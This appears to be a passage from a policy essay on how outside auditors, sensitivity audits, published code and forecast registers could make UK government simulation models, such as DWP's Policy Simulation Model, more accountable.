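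Macpherson's distinction between two kinds of external audit makes the task more manageable. One checks whether all the calculations are correct, which is expensive but probably only necessary once. The other checks whether the results are reasonable, which is quicker but has to be repeated each time officials use the model. Outside auditors could examine DWP's Policy Simulation Model thoroughly in a quiet period and again after major changes. While a bill is going through Parliament, they would only need to check the new assumptions, which might add days rather than months.

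Public bodies could do this without releasing confidential records. For example, when the British Business Bank and a contractor built a model to estimate losses on government loan guarantees, the business department asked the Government Actuary's Department to audit it. The NAO thought this was a good example of active oversight. But the business department was ultimately accountable for the money and also chose the auditor. Under Luo and colleagues' condition, someone else would have to control the validation. Parliament or the OBR could choose the reviewer, who could publish the findings without the department's permission.

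Reviews can also become a formality. The business department gave every model a quality assurance score and expected business-critical ones to reach at least 90 per cent. The NAO regarded this as good practice, and the scores help managers find neglected models. But a high score mostly shows that staff completed the required checks, and staff with a target have a reason to score generously. An auditor could reduce this risk by picking a few models at random each year and repeating the checks.

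Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". Each report would cover who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret the results and how officials have used it. Developers would keep updating the report with successes and failures.

UK analysts should already write down much of this under the AQuA Book, so those who have done so would have little extra work. But the NAO found that many had not, and some models in its case studies had no technical guide or record of checks. A published report can also leave out what matters most, as DWP's public record of its advances model does. The most useful question in Luo and colleagues' list may be why the validation was sufficient, because a developer can't answer it just by listing the checks. But suppliers have little reason to publish their failures,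 so a government would probably have to require publication in the contract.

### Questions, assumptions and framing

Luo and colleagues note that legislators often lack the technical knowledge to question a simulation. They cite a 2023 guide by Paul Smits and Giulia Listorti of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to the questions to ask when someone presents a simulation model in policymaking. The Commission also keeps an inventory of the models it uses. An inventory lets outsiders know that a model exists, which the UK's outdated lists often failed to do, and the questions help them challenge it. Both are inexpensive and reveal no personal data, but neither gives legislators the power to require an answer.

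Analysts doing ordinary sensitivity analysis change a model's inputs and see how much the result moves. In sensitivity auditing, which the statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed, an auditor also asks who framed the question, which assumptions are unstated, and whether the result is more precise than the evidence allows. Saltelli and colleagues similarly urged modellers, in a 2020 manifesto in *Nature*, to pay attention to assumptions, overconfidence, framing, consequences and what they do not know.

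Sensitivity analysis of the 2025 welfare estimates would have varied DWP's assumptions about which claimants would lose their disability benefit. A sensitivity audit would also have questioned DWP's disputed choice of baseline.

The numerical part of a review can take hours or days, depending on how many combinations of assumptions it tests. Suppose a model has ten uncertain assumptions, each with two reasonable values, and one run takes ten minutes. Changing one assumption at a time takes 11 runs, including the original, or just under two hours. Testing every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, or about a week on one computer. The shorter test misses cases where two assumptions matter only in combination, but a department could publish its results before a vote and those of the full test later.

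The questions about framing take more judgement. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether DWP's baseline was misleading, and ministers could dismiss the criticism as political. An audit would also reveal little if the department chose to vary only the assumptions that hardly affect the result. It would be more convincing if the auditor chose which assumptions to vary.

### Open code

The AQuA Book encourages departments to publish code where possible. Benefit rules written as a program contain no personal data, so confidentiality is a weak reason to keep them secret. DWP could publish the program with invented households to run it on, as CeMPA does with UKMOD, and keep the real records in a secure system. Preparing old code for publication would take staff time, but analysts could do this before any particular bill so that it doesn't delay a decision.

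Open code mainly helps people find programming mistakes, not bad data or wrong assumptions about behaviour, so DWP would also need to publish its take-up assumptions and caseload targets. Even then, few outsiders have the skills to review a large model, and publishing the code doesn't improve it unless someone reads it. A small grant for universities to rerun important official estimates might achieve more than publication alone.

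Open code is less helpful for a language-model simulation. A department could publish its prompts and the program that adds up the answers, but if a company owns the language model, outsiders still cannot inspect how the model produces those answers. The company may change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the run. For models like these, which the AQuA Book calls black boxes, the Analysis Function puts more weight on subject experts checking the outputs.

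### Recording forecasts

The easiest proposal to carry out is to record each forecast so that someone can check it later. Each entry would list the baseline, the year, the range, the model version and a date for comparing the forecast with the outcome. Writing an entry would take an analyst a few hours and require no personal data.

Nobody can check the poverty estimate for the two-child limit directly, but it depends on intermediate estimates that can later be checked against payment records, such as the number of families who get more money and the average increase. If those are badly wrong, the poverty estimate probably is too.

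Keeping the old version of a model helps officials explain why a forecast was wrong. Suppose they forecast that a reform will cost £500 million, but it costs £620 million. They rerun the old model with actual unemployment and wages, and it gives £560 million. About £60 million of the error then comes from the economic forecast. The rest comes from the model, its other data or the way officials carried out the policy.

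Governments often neglect this kind of follow-up. The Prime Minister's Implementation Unit looked at the UK government's major projects in late 2019 and found that only 8 per cent of the £432 billion of spending had robust impact evaluation plans. The government launched a public register of evaluations on 31 March 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report*. Departments must use the register, enter a planned publication date for each evaluation and explain any delay.

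The register covers evaluations, but the government could extend it to the forecasts behind major reforms. The Treasury can already withhold money from a department that breaks the evaluation conditions attached to its funding, or reduce how much the department may spend without approval. It could attach a similar condition to forecasts, so a department that never revisited its predictions would find it harder to get money for the next reform.
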